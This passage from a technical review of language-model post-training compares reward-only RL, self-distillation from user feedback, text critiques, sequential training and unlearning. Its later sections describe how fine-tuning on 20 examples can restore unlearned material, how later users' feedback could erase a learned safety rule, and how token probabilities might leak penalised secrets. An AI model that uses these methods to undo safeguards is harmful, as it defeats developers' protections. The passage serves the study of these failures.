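When YSS and colleagues kept all rewards and removed all penalties, the model did about as well as with DAPO. They turned this into a method that updates only on responses that score above their group's average. Over 600 steps, with three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, it was generally more stable than GRPO and two variants, and its final accuracy was as good or better. The gains were clearest where the other methods collapsed. In the single-step study, GRPO finished training without collapsing, and removing the penalties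 lowered the score by 1.3 points. Penalties may therefore help when training is stable, but they may also be the first thing to remove if it becomes unstable.

### Variety after hundreds of steps

The loss of acceptable alternatives is harder to see than a collapse. In *SPS*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for it by counting the problems a model solves at least once in 128 attempts. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 problems and took the checkpoint with the best average accuracy within 700 steps. The table averages their results over five competitions with 30 problems each.

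| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 34.7% |
| GRPO, 3,000 problems | 36.7% | 48.0% |
| GRPO, 5,000 problems | 36.0% | 50.7% |
| GRPO, 10,000 problems | 37.3% | 47.3% |
| SPS, 3,000 problems | 42.0% | 50.0% |
| SPS, 5,000 problems | 45.3% | 48.7% |
| SPS, 10,000 problems | 45.3% | 51.3% |

GRPO reduced the smaller model's range and greatly increased the larger one's. Huo and colleagues suspect that the smaller model starts with a more sharply peaked distribution, which makes squeezing worse. The scores are consistent with that explanation but do not show where the probability went. The smaller model's range also fell by only four to six problems out of 150.

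SPS alternates GRPO with short supervised stages on the model's own responses, favouring those to which the model assigns low probability. Some of these responses are wrong, so the supervised term restores variety instead of teaching good answers. The results warrant caution because the supervised stages used a learning rate one-thousandth of GRPO's and probably changed the model very little. In the larger model with 5,000 problems, SPS also did worse than GRPO, with average first-attempt accuracy of 5.6% compared with 8.7%.

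### Learning from conversation

A deployed chatbot gets feedback from its users' replies rather than from the grader that reinforcement learning requires. The CRINGE loss (contrastive iterative negative generation) of Adolphs and colleagues was an early method for repeated negative feedback in dialogue. The model writes new replies, a classifier labels them, and the next round of training combines them with replay of the earlier data.

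*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses self-distillation without the classifier, giving the teacher the user's next message as extra information. Each token's advantage is again the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's.

In one example, a user asks for a yes or no answer, the model adds an explanation, and the user complains. The complaint makes the extra words less likely under the teacher, so training lowers their probability. A token whose probability falls from 60% to 6% gets an advantage of −2.3. An unrelated message, such as a sudden arithmetic question, hardly changes the teacher's predictions, so it causes almost no update.

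The researchers first trained on about 50,000 logged exchanges from 14,000 real conversations, in which older GPT models wrote the replies. The table shows scores after training, with scores before training in brackets.

| Model and training | Chat | Following instructions | Mathematics and coding | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, self-distillation | 46.1 (37.9) | 83.2 (81.9) | 7.8 (9.0) | 58.0 (58.1) |
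| Qwen3-4B, supervision on the logged replies | 18.9 (37.9) | 73.2 (81.9) | 3.1 (9.0) | 51.2 (58.1) |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 51.9 (49.3) | 85.0 (83.9) | 15.5 (14.0) | 63.3 (62.5) |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation on unfiltered conversations | 50.7 (49.3) | 84.5 (83.9) | 13.4 (14.0) | 62.4 (62.5) |

Self-distillation mostly preserved other abilities, with small losses in mathematics and coding. Purely supervised training on the same replies did far more damage. Many of those replies came from weaker models, and users expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

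The same paper contains one of the few direct measurements of retention over successive feedback. Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences in sequence, with 500 simulated user interactions for each. The researchers compared the model with the checkpoint saved when each preference was introduced. The model kept the earlier preferences while it learned the later ones, even though the loss included neither replay nor a fixed reference model.

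After Qwen3-4B had learned one style for 250 interactions, the simulated user began to prefer the opposite, and the model soon reversed what it had learned. This is useful when a user's taste changes, but Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that later users could remove a learned safety rule in the same way. Their online tests measured preferences about the style and content of responses, so they do not show whether rare harmful outputs became more common.

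Written criticism can also help a model produce better answers. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model attempts a task, reads a critique and writes a revision. Training then changes the model's probability of producing that revision without the critique. The revision's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts.

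Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If 25% of first attempts succeed, a correct revision has an advantage of +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. Once 90% succeed, the advantages become +0.10 and −0.90. Training therefore pushes down harder on each wrong revision as the model improves, although wrong revisions should also become rarer.

Sampling offers less protection here than in ordinary reinforcement learning. The model wrote the revision with the critique in view, so the revision may be very unlikely without it. An exact correction would multiply each update by the ratio of the revision's probabilities without and with the critique, but Song and colleagues found that this made the updates too erratic, and that training was more stable and gave better results without it. Training only on correct revisions did worse than methods that also used the wrong ones through a baseline.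 This favours still pushing down bad outputs to some degree, even when good revisions are available.

*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (Guo, Liu et al., 2026) adds a supervised term of another kind. The model learns to predict how software will respond to its actions, and also learns from a teacher that has seen the response. The teacher's parameters are a moving average of the student's, so the teacher changes more slowly than the student but isn't anchored to a fixed model. With Qwen3-8B, the method beat self-distillation alone by 6.4 percentage points on customer-service tasks and 10.7 on tasks that involve several apps. It beat GRPO by 4.1 and 3.6 points, respectively. The added term trains the model to predict the software's responses rather than to choose better actions, so it improves behaviour only indirectly, through shared parameters and a better-informed teacher.

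### Successive training stages

Developers often train for instruction following, mathematics, coding and safety in separate stages. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, tested whether this makes a model harder to train later. They measured effective rank, which describes how evenly the variation in hidden vectors is spread across dimensions. A value of 1 means every dimension varies equally. At each checkpoint, they also trained the model on a new task for a fixed amount of time and recorded its score.

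| Latest stage | Score on the stage's own task | Effective rank | Score on a new task after brief training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | 0.74 | 71.0 |
| General instructions | 62.8 | 0.71 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics | 67.5 | 0.66 | 66.8 |
| Coding | 66.9 | 0.63 | 64.9 |
| Safety | 70.1 | 0.58 | 60.7 |

All four stages used supervised training, so a model can become less adaptable without any push-down, even when it learns from good examples. If the same happens with sequential feedback, later corrections would take more training to learn. However, the evidence is weak because the results in the table come from one model family, lack confidence intervals, and do not separate the effect of changing tasks from the effect of longer training.

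Requests to unlearn material also arrive in sequence. In *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, damage built up over three such requests even when training included a loss on retained material. The minimal targeted update avoids this in theory, because the order of deletions does not affect its result. Gradient ascent lacks this property because each request starts from a model that carries any side effects of the previous one.

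### Penalised text that returns

Push-down training can teach a model the text that it is meant to suppress. To avoid a particular password, for example, the model has to recognise it. Roger (2023), in *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested whether such knowledge could later make the text more likely. The passwords were 16 tokens long, with 26 possible tokens at each position, and the model was Pythia-160M. Training had three phases:

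1. The model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular".
2. DPO trained it to prefer random passwords to 2,560 fixed ones after the same word. Each fixed password appeared 60 times, so the model could memorise what to avoid.
3. Supervised training taught it to write 95% of the fixed passwords after the word "reverse". DPO continued to penalise all the fixed passwords after "regular".

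The remaining 5% appeared in training only as text to avoid. During the third phase, they still became 13% more likely than under random guessing, on average over eight runs. The model had partly generalised from writing the specific penalised passwords it was taught to write to writing penalised passwords in general.

The effect was small, and Roger had to freeze half of the network and use the two prefixes to produce it. It also appeared only in some models, and the 13% is its peak during the third phase. A random guess has a one in 4 × 10^22 chance of matching a whole password, so the model still had almost no chance of writing one. The experiment still shows that text can become more likely in a new context after training has only ever penalised it. Roger recommends limiting sensitive information even in examples that receive the lowest reward. Someone who can see the model's probabilities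 might also recover this information by looking for unusually unlikely tokens.

Unlearned text returns more easily, because the model knew it before training began to push it down. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied 14 unlearning methods to the *TOFU* task and then fine-tuned each model on 20 of the examples it was supposed to forget. With every method, the model recovered a substantial part of the other forgotten material. An attacker could do this deliberately to a released model, and a developer might do it by accident if a later round of training included related text.

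The researchers traced this to how far the methods push. They measured the margin

m = log p(correct token) − log p(most likely other token)

at the point in each answer where the model is least certain. They then compared it with the margin in a model that had never seen the forgotten material. In 41 of 42 combinations of method and model size, the unlearned model's average margin was higher, so it still favoured the correct token more than the comparison model did. In the remaining combination, the model had lost its general abilities.

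For many methods, the downward push on the correct token weakens as that token becomes unlikely, while the supervised term on retained material keeps similar text probable. These two effects balance before the margin reaches the comparison model's level. For methods whose push does not weaken, the paper assumes a similar balance without deriving it. The supervised term can therefore protect general ability and still leave the unwanted knowledge easy to restore.

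Their remedy adds a loss that keeps pushing until the margin is low enough:

loss = (1/κ) · log(1 + exp[κ(m − m_ref)])

Here m_ref is the comparison model's margin, and κ sets how sharply the push weakens as the margin m falls below m_ref. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 1% and its strongest competitor 10%, so m is −2.3. If m_ref is −5.7 and κ is 1, the loss pushes down the correct token's logit with a strength of 0.97, compared with 0.01 under unlikelihood.

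This loss also determines where the probability goes. The softmax denominator cancels in m, so each step lowers the correct token's logit and raises the strongest competitor's by the same amount. A fluent wrong answer is acceptable when the aim is to forget an invented author, but if the aim were to correct an error, the same loss could promote another one.

A forward-KL anchor on unrelated instructions limits the wider damage. After the 20-example attack, the average overlap between the models' answers and the forgotten text was 0.18 with the anchor and 0.41 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The main drawback was that the models performed worse on the material they were meant to retain.

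### Which condition was missing

Four conditions might have prevented these failures: fresh samples from the current model, replay of earlier feedback, a fixed anchor, and clear differences between good and bad outputs. The table lists each failure with the missing condition that best explains it. It includes the earlier experiment in which Le Roux and colleagues trained a model on its original solutions.

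| Failure | Safeguards in place | Likely missing condition |
|---|---|---|
| Search training collapsed | Fresh samples, clipping, very weak KL penalty | Clearly different good and bad outputs |
| Accuracy collapsed in training on old mathematics solutions | Supervision on correct solutions | Fresh samples |
| Later feedback reversed an earlier preference | Fresh samples | A fixed anchor, if the earlier preference should last |
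| Twenty examples restored unlearned text | Supervision on retained material during unlearning | Replay of the push-down loss in the later round |
| Penalised passwords gained probability after a new prompt | Continued penalties after the old prompt | Fresh samples after the new prompt |

Some of these diagnoses are inferences, because few experiments were rerun with the missing condition added. The search experiment restored stability by protecting the probability of correct responses, not by making good and bad responses more distinct. A lack of replay better explains the return of unlearned text than the lack of a fixed anchor does, since an anchor to the model before unlearning would help bring the text back.

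Meeting one condition does not make up for missing another. The search models trained on fresh samples throughout and still collapsed. In the password experiment, the penalties continued to the end of training but applied only after the word "regular", so nothing in the loss kept the remaining passwords unlikely after "reverse".
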